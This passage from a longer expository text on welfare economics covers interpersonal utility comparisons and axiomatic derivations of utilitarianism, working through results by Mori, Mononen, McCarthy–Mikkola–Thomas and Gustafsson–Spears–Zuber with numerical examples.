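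Their application to prices shows how the scale can decide an ordinary policy question. A seller with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35, or must charge everyone $30. Economists often measure the benefit to buyers by consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid and what they do pay:

| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
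| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Students' scaled utility | 0.25 | about 0.06 |
| Adults' scaled utility | 0.25 | about 0.33 |

Measured in money, total surplus is higher with one price ($82,500) than with separate prices ($71,250). On the other scale, each group has a utility of 1 when the price equals the production cost and 0 when it gets no benefit from the good. If there are equally many students and adults, separate prices are better on this scale, because moving to a single price hurts students more than it helps adults. The single price is better only if students make up less than about 29% of buyers.

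### Favouring equally large groups

If each person gets their own outcome, a planner can favour one group and then another, even if the groups want different things. In *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle*, Al-Najjar and Pomatto (2018) consider a society with infinitely many members, each of whom has a best and a worst outcome. Suppose that everyone in one group gets their best outcome and everyone else gets their worst. Under the paper's anonymity axiom, it would be equally good to favour any other group that makes up the same share of the population.

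This axiom covers only the most extreme distributions, but a weak Pareto principle extends it to all the others. Al-Najjar and Pomatto apply the Pareto principle only to lotteries in which people's results are independent. Suppose Ann's outcome has a utility of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. She finds it exactly as good as an 80% chance of her best outcome and a 20% chance of her worst. Now suppose the planner replaces everyone's outcome with a gamble of this kind, and the gambles are independent. Everyone is indifferent to the change, so by the Pareto principle the planner is too.

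In an infinite population, luck evens out, and the share of people who get their best outcome equals the average utility. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who those people are. The planner's evaluation of any distribution can therefore depend only on the average utility. For risky policies, the planner maximizes the expected value of

g(average utility),

where g is an increasing function. The common scale again runs from each person's worst outcome to their best, and anonymity ensures that this distance counts equally for everyone. The disability case counts against this assumption, as it did against Ma and Safra's.

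When there is no risk, g makes no difference, and the planner prefers a higher average. Nor does g make a difference among policies with independent risks, because their average result is certain. g matters when many people do well or badly together. Suppose that under policy A, a single coin toss gives everyone either a good outcome with utility 1 or a bad one with utility 0. Under policy B, each person has a separate toss. Policy A is worth half of g(1) plus half of g(0), while B is worth g(0.5). If g is the square root, A is worth 0.5 and B about 0.71, so the planner prefers B. If g is the square, A is still worth 0.5 but B is worth 0.25, so the planner prefers A.

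As with Fleurbaey's coin tosses, each person has the same chance under both policies, and a planner who wants equal results might favour A. A planner with a concave g has the opposite concern, that everyone might do badly at once. If the Pareto principle applied to all lotteries, the planner would have to treat A and B as equally good, and g would have to be a straight line.

### Using people's views of each other

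People already compare gains to different people when they choose between charities or vote for a tax. Mori uses these comparisons as the common scale. Mori first assumes *individual sovereignty*, which means that if two lotteries differ only in what happens to Ann, society ranks them as she does. If people also don't care how their own outcomes correlate with those of others, society's utility is a weighted sum of everyone's self-regarding utilities, which describe their preferences about their own outcomes. Other people's opinions about what Ann should have can affect only her weight.

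To determine the weights, Mori assumes that each person's own preferences have the same form. Under this assumption, everyone accepts Bob's preferences about his own life, including his attitude to risk, and gives his interests at least some weight. Mori acknowledges that this is demanding, but it lets us ask each person how much a certain improvement for Ann is worth compared with a certain improvement for Bob.

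Suppose Ann says her improvement is worth 8 times as much as Bob's, Bob says it is worth a quarter as much, and Cleo says 4 times as much. Society then takes the geometric mean, the cube root of 8 × ¼ × 4, which is 2. The ordinary average would be about 4.1. If we had instead asked how much Bob's improvement is worth compared with Ann's, the answers would have been 1/8, 4 and 1/4, which average about 1.5. Ordinary averages would therefore make each improvement worth more than the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it values Ann's improvement at 2 times Bob's whichever way we ask the question.

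Mori's theorem derives this rule for three or more people from anonymity and two other axioms. Unanimity requires that if everyone has the same preferences, society shares them. *Independence of outside concerns* requires that when only Ann and Bob are at stake, society's preferences depend only on people's preferences about Ann and Bob. Society's rate between Ann and Bob must therefore depend only on people's rates between those two. Society's rate between Ann and Cleo must also equal its rate between Ann and Bob times its rate between Bob and Cleo. Only the geometric mean satisfies this requirement and all three axioms.

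The units no longer cause a problem. If we double the numbers that describe Bob's self-regarding utility, everyone's weight on them halves, and so does society's. Anonymity now makes everyone's opinion about the weights count equally, but it does not give Ann and Bob equal weight. In the example, people's opinions make Ann's improvement worth twice as much as Bob's. If most people care little about a minority, the social welfare function will give that minority little weight. Mori accepts that this is a serious concern, and notes that scaling each person's full preferences from 0 to 1 would also allow prejudice to affect the weights.

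The rule can even reject a change that everyone wants. Suppose all three people give Ann's utility a weight of 1. Ann also gives 1 to Bob and to Cleo, while Bob and Cleo each give 1 to themselves and 1/8 to each other. The geometric means of these weights are 1 for Ann and 1/2 for each of the others. Consider a policy that lowers Ann's utility by 1.05 and raises Bob's and Cleo's by 1 each. Ann values it at 0.95, and Bob and Cleo each value it at 0.075. Its social value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1.05 = −0.05, so the rule rejects it.

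Defenders of the rule could say that Ann's generosity shouldn't count against her own interests. It is still odd for society to protect her from a sacrifice she wants to make, when the two people who would benefit want it too.

### Finding the scale in society's choices

Under some rules that are not weighted sums, society's choices reveal the common scale. In Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, individuals maximize expected utility, but society's ranking may depart from expected utility theory. Like Gajdos and Kandil's ignorant observer, the planner has a set of possible weights and judges each lottery by those weights that give it the lowest total.

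Suppose there are two people, and the planner adds half the lower utility to half the average. If Ann is worse off, the total is

0.75 × Ann's utility + 0.25 × Bob's utility,

and if Bob is worse off, the weights are the other way round. The planner will give up almost three units of Bob's utility for one of Ann's when she is worse off, but less than a third of a unit when he is. By observing where this rate changes, we learn when the planner considers the two equally well off. If we doubled Bob's numbers, the change would come when his number was twice Ann's, and a rule based on the lower number would no longer describe the planner's choices.

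A planner who uses a plain sum has the same rate of exchange everywhere, so we can always double Bob's utilities and halve his weight without changing the planner's choices. Mononen proves that, if people's utilities can vary independently, we can identify the scale behind a lowest-total rule if and only if every redistribution of utility that benefits one person at another's expense changes society's welfare in some situation. The plain sum fails this condition because moving one unit from Ann to Bob never changes the total. When the condition holds, society's choices determine the smallest set of weights that describes the planner, and they determine everyone's utilities up to a common unit and starting point. Whether the method extends to other kinds of rule is an open question.

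This works only if Ann is better off under some of the planner's options and Bob is better off under others. If Bob is better off under every option, the planner in the example always uses weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a weighted sum with no natural units. The scale also depends on the planner's judgment of when Ann and Bob are equally well off, and another planner may disagree.

Identifying the weights doesn't make them impartial either. A planner who lets Ann's weight vary between 0.5 and 0.9, and gives Bob the rest, can satisfy Mononen's condition while favouring Ann. But a common scale lets us check for this, because anonymity would require that if Ann's weight can be 0.9, Bob's can be too.

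## A proof by averaging over permutations

The swap argument works only for a ranking that is already a sum. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove a theorem that doesn't assume the ranking is a sum. They use a stronger form of anonymity to show that any situation is exactly as good as one in which everyone faces the average of the original lotteries.

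McCarthy and colleagues assume a single *individual ranking* of lotteries that applies to whoever faces them, rather than looking for a common scale for Ann's and Bob's utilities. Lottery p is at least as good for Ann as r is for Bob exactly when p ranks at least as high as r. The ranking has to be transitive, but it can be incomplete and need not follow expected utility. Using a single ranking is a strong assumption if people differ in their attitudes to risk. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the ranking could reflect people's idealised preferences, objective facts about welfare, the planner's own judgment or a social consensus.

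The social ranking in their theorem, which can be incomplete, compares *policies*. A policy is a lottery over complete lists of who gets what, such as a coin toss that decides whether Ann or Bob wins a prize. A policy gives each person i a lottery p_i and also determines whether people win together or at each other's expense.

### The three axioms

*Anteriority*: if each person faces the same lottery under two policies, the policies are equally good.

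Suppose one policy gives everyone the same outcome, determined by a single draw from p, and another policy does the same with a single draw from r. By *Reduction to Prospects*, the first policy is at least as good as the second exactly when p is at least as good as r for one person.

*Two-Stage Anonymity*: suppose a chance device selects policy L with probability α and policy M otherwise, where α is a ratio of whole numbers. Permuting the people in L, while leaving M as it is, makes the combination neither better nor worse. Writing ∼ for "exactly as good as",

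αL + (1 − α)M ∼ α(σL) + (1 − α)M.

If α is 1, this is ordinary anonymity. It is stronger in general because it also lets us permute people in only one part of a mixture. Anyone who accepts ordinary anonymity and the independence axiom for society must accept it, since σL is as good as L by anonymity, and independence lets us substitute one for the other inside a mixture.

McCarthy and colleagues prefer a defence that doesn't use independence. They argue that two policies are equally good if they give the same probability to every pattern of outcomes, where the pattern is the number of people who get each outcome, regardless of who they are. Their reason is that such policies look the same once the uncertainty is over and we ignore names. Permuting people in L never changes the pattern, so Two-Stage Anonymity follows.

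### Averaging the lotteries

Suppose a policy gives Ann the lottery p and Bob the lottery r. Tossing a coin first and carrying out the policy either way changes nothing. Now let Ann and Bob trade places if the coin lands tails. By Two-Stage Anonymity, the new policy is as good as the old one. Under the new policy, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of facing p or r, so both face the average lottery ½p + ½r.

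By Anteriority, this is as good as a policy in which a single draw from the average lottery gives both people the same outcome. By Reduction to Prospects, we can compare two such policies by asking which average lottery is better for one person.

With n people there are n! permutations, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. We treat the original policy as a mixture of n! copies of itself and permute the copies one at a time, each in a different way. Every step leaves the mixture equally good. Each person ends up in any given position in (n − 1)! of the n! permutations, and so has a 1/n chance of it. Everyone therefore faces

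p̄ = (1/n)(p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n),

and one policy is at least as good as another exactly when its average lottery is at least as good for one person.

For three groups of equal size, averaging over three rotations is enough. If (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) each have probability 1/3, every group's overall chance of a decent income is 0.5. The profile (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) is therefore as good as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the planner who adds square roots must reject one of the axioms.

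Conversely, ranking policies by their average lottery satisfies all three axioms whatever the individual ranking is, because permuting people never changes the average. Each individual ranking therefore generates exactly one social ranking. The result does not require continuity or separability, and with two people it does not require the Thomsen condition either.

### Equal chances as a conclusion

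The average p̄ is the lottery that Harsanyi's observer would face with an equal chance of being anyone. But the proof doesn't assume that anyone is ignorant of who they are. The 1/n comes from counting how often each person occupies each position, so McCarthy and colleagues treat the veil of ignorance "as a derived principle".

This avoids the dispute over whether ignorance justifies equal chances. Two-Stage Anonymity still contains the ethical judgment that it doesn't matter who gets what, but a critic can now attack that judgment directly.

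If the individual ranking follows expected utility, the utilitarian sum appears in one step. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts, so

U(p̄) = (1/n)(U(p_1) + ... + U(p_n)).

The common evaluation H is then U. Harsanyi assumed the Pareto principle and expected utility for both individuals and society. Here we need to assume expected utility only for the individual ranking, and the rest follows.

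For groups, p̄ is the pooled distribution of the whole population. Any two societies with the same pooled distribution are therefore equally good, even if parents determine everything in one and nothing in the other. This indifference, which Wienand and colleagues designed their welfare function to avoid, now follows without any assumption about expected utility.

### Which axiom excludes a concave φ

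In Diamond's example, giving Ann the prize makes her lottery a sure win and Bob's a sure loss, so the average of their lotteries is an even chance of the prize. A coin toss gives each of them an even chance, so the average is the same. Giving Ann the prize and tossing the coin are therefore equally good, but a planner with a strictly concave φ prefers the toss, as Diamond did.

This planner's score satisfies Anteriority because it depends only on each person's own lottery. It also satisfies Reduction to Prospects, since it equals U(p) when everyone faces p. The planner accepts ordinary anonymity as well, and considers a gift to Ann as good as a gift to Bob. But the planner rejects Two-Stage Anonymity. Suppose Ann will get a prize however a coin lands, and we change the plan so that Bob gets it if the coin lands tails. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that the two plans are equally good, but the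 planner prefers the second because it gives Bob a chance.

In general, let Ann's expected utility be a and Bob's b. After the replacement, each has (a + b)/2, so Two-Stage Anonymity requires

φ(a) + φ(b) = 2φ((a + b)/2).

For a strictly concave φ, the right side is larger whenever a and b differ. An increasing φ that satisfies the equation for all a and b must be a straight line. Wienand and colleagues require only that averaging two types' lotteries be at least as good as leaving them unchanged, which permits both the utilitarian's indifference and Diamond's preference.

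The other two axioms exclude different kinds of concern for the worse off:

| Where the planner applies square roots | A resulting preference | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|
| To each person's expected utility | Tossing a coin for the prize over giving it to Ann | Two-Stage Anonymity |
| To utilities in each possible result, before converting that result to an equal level and averaging over results | One toss that makes both win or both lose, over a toss for a single prize | Anteriority |
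| To each person's final utility, averaging the square roots themselves | Utility 0.5 for everyone for certain, over an even chance that everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 0 | Reduction to Prospects |

The planner in the last row is a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This planner violates Reduction to Prospects if a certain 0.5 is no better for a person than the gamble. If the certain 0.5 is better for a person, by exactly as much as the square roots imply, the same social ranking satisfies all three axioms.

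McCarthy and colleagues' defence of Two-Stage Anonymity is unlikely to persuade Diamond. The gift and the toss both end with one winner and one loser, but Diamond argued that it also matters whether Bob had a chance. Two-Stage Anonymity also conflicts with the generalized utilitarianism of Grant and colleagues, whose observer can apply a different φ to each person. So someone can fully accept anonymity between people and still reject the axiom that the averaging proof depends on.

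### Rankings without completeness, continuity or independence

Suppose that neither a long, quiet life nor a short, brilliant one is better for a person, and that they aren't equally good, so the two lives are incomparable. By Reduction to Prospects, a society in which everyone has the quiet life is incomparable with one in which everyone has the brilliant life. But if Ann has one life and Bob the other, swapping their lives results in an equally good society, because the average lottery is the same. This is true even though each of them would be exchanging one life for an incomparable one.

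We can model such gaps with several utility functions, calling one lottery at least as good as another only if every function gives it at least as high an expected value. The averaging theorem then implies that one policy ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function gives it at least as high an expected total utility. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, apply this kind of ranking to populations of different sizes, where some economists and philosophers have thought incompleteness especially plausible.

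The individual ranking can also be discontinuous. Suppose people compare two lotteries by the worst outcome whose probability differs between them, and prefer the lottery that makes it less likely. When there is no risk, the averaging theorem turns this extremely cautious rule into leximin. If the numbers are now final outcomes, (0.3, 0.3, 1) beats (0.299, 1, 1) because the average lottery for the second gives a one-in-three chance of 0.299, while the first gives none.

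To see what happens without independence, suppose a person values a lottery by starting from the worst outcome and multiplying each further gain by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. An even chance of 1, with 0 otherwise, is then worth only 0.25. McCarthy and colleagues use this rule to compare societies of four people:

| Outcomes | Value of the average lottery |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
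| (5, 0, 1, 1) | 0.8125 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3125 |

The planner prefers (1, 1) to (5, 0) for the first two people if the others have 1, but prefers (5, 0) if the others have 0. This violates separability, so the ranking has no additive representation even though everyone has an equal chance in the average. An egalitarian might welcome the result, since choosing (5, 0) gives up perfect equality when the others have 1, whereas neither option is perfectly equal when the others have 0.

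The theorem also allows the earlier planner, who gave weights of 3, 2 and 1 to the lowest, middle and highest numbers, if those numbers are final outcomes. People then only need to value an equal chance of three outcomes by giving the lowest, middle and highest outcomes weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the numbers are chances of a decent income, though, the theorem excludes this planner, because it implies that (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) is as good as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the planner prefers the second.

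McCarthy and colleagues prove that for a fixed population, every ranking of riskless societies that satisfies anonymity is compatible with their axioms, because some individual ranking always generates it. Without further assumptions about how good lotteries are for individuals, the averaging theorem therefore places no restrictions on a planner's riskless choices beyond anonymity.

### The price of giving up independence

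Averaging treats differences between people as if they were uncertainty for one person, which has odd consequences if people dislike uncertainty for its own sake. Suppose tea and coffee are equally good for everyone, but any gamble between them is worse than either. The theorem then ranks a society in which Ann has tea and Bob has coffee below one in which both have tea, even though neither person is worse off or faces uncertainty in the first society.

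Under the rule with squared chances, the planner can even go against the preference of the only person affected by a choice. Suppose Bob gets 1 in any case, while Ann can have either 0.3 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0. Ann is better off with the certain 0.3, since the gamble is worth 0.25 to her. In the average lottery, however, the certain option becomes an even chance of 0.3 or 1, worth 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475, and the gamble becomes a 75% chance of 1, worth 0.5625. The planner therefore chooses the gamble, which violates the Pareto principle. If Bob instead gets 0 in any case, the certain option is worth 0.075 and the gamble 0.0625, so the planner chooses the certain option, as Ann would.

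McCarthy and colleagues show that such failures are systematic. If their axioms hold for populations of every size and people's lotteries can vary enough, then independence for rational probabilities, separability and a suitably extended Pareto principle are equivalent. Someone who rejects independence for individuals must therefore give up the Pareto principle or Two-Stage Anonymity. McCarthy and colleagues mention weakening Two-Stage Anonymity as an alternative but leave it for later work.

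The planner may also choose a policy that will turn out worse than the alternative whatever happens. For two people, the squared-chance rule gives weight 3/4 to the lower outcome and 1/4 to the higher. Both (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) score 0, while (−1/8, −1/8) scores −1/8. But if a coin toss decides between the first two, the average lottery gives −2, −1, 3 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each, and it scores −1/4. The planner therefore prefers (−1/8, −1/8) to the toss, although either result of the toss would score higher.

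A planner could rule this out by requiring the social ranking to respect *stochastic dominance*, under which one policy is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of social goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level. But for complete and suitably continuous individual rankings, McCarthy and colleagues prove that this requirement again leads to expected utility and the utilitarian sum. Their theorem shows that equal chances don't depend on independence, but dropping independence will help few people who want to avoid these consequences.

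### Additivity from dominance

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) start from two dominance principles in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. They consider at least three people and a finite number of equally likely states, with a real number for each person's utility in each state. *Social Statewise Dominance* requires that a policy is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state, and better if its result is also better in some state. *Individual Stochastic Dominance* requires that a policy is at least as good as another if, for each person, we can rearrange the states so that the person's utility is at least as high in every state. The policy is better if someone's utility is then also higher in some state.

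They require completeness only for results that are certain. The two dominance axioms then imply separability for such results, by a coin-toss argument like the one used against the rank-weighted planner. With continuity, Debreu's theorem gives a sum within each state. A further axiom, *Compensation*, requires that adjusting one person's utility can make up for any change in everyone else's.

To extend the sum across states, Gustafsson and colleagues move everything into one state. Their illustration has only two people and adds utilities as they are. With numbers, it might go as follows:

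| Step | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Give the total to Ann in heads and to Bob in tails | (4, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Move Bob's 6 from tails to heads | (4, 6) | (0, 0) |
| Give Ann the total in heads | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |

The second and last rows replace results with equally good ones. Moving Bob's 6 leaves his lottery unchanged, so the policies before and after the move are equally good by Anteriority, which follows from Individual Stochastic Dominance. In this way, we can reduce every policy to a single number for Ann and compare the numbers.

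In the general theorem, the planner maximizes the expected value of

φ_1(u_1) + ... + φ_n(u_n),

where u_i is person i's final utility and each φ_i is continuous, increasing and unbounded. An impartiality axiom makes all the φ_i the same function φ. Anonymity therefore plays the same role as in the swap argument, making the terms alike once the sum exists, whereas McCarthy and colleagues use it before there is any sum. Compensation excludes functions such as −e^(−θt), which never rises above 0.

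A concave φ in this formula doesn't answer Diamond's objection, because φ applies to final utilities. A gift to Ann and a coin toss for the prize both score φ(1) + φ(0). But a concave φ favours (0.5, 0.5) over (1, 0), and Gustafsson and colleagues use this pair to compare the two theorems. Suppose the individual ranking compares lotteries only when one stochastically dominates the other. A certain 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0 are then incomparable, and so, for McCarthy and colleagues, are the two societies. Gustafsson and colleagues' planner can compare them, because the completeness axiom requires a ranking of riskless societies, and prefers the equal one if φ(0.5) is greater than ½φ(0) + ½φ(1). McCarthy and colleagues instead derive that ranking from how good lotteries are for individuals.

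Both proofs rely on Anteriority, so neither will convince someone who would rather have Ann and Bob win or lose together. Gustafsson and colleagues weaken this assumption in a second theorem, for populations of varying size. The theorem's dominance axiom lets us rearrange states only in the same way for everyone who is certain to exist, and only if nobody else is affected. We therefore can no longer swap heads and tails for Bob alone if Ann is also certain to exist.

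The proof gets around this restriction by adding people. Together, the theorem's axioms imply a *critical level* of utility at which an additional person makes a population neither better nor worse. Suppose Ann and Bob exist if a coin lands heads, and Bob and Cleo exist if it lands tails. By anonymity, we can give the two utilities in tails to Cleo and Dan, and then add Cleo and Dan at the critical level in heads. Both are now certain to exist, so we can swap their utilities in heads with their utilities in tails, moving both people together. All four original utilities are then in heads, and everyone in tails is at the critical level.

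The axioms in this second theorem jointly require that a toss in which Ann and Bob win or lose together be as good as a toss for a single prize, though no one axiom requires this by itself. A planner who prefers the first toss therefore has to reject at least one of the axioms.
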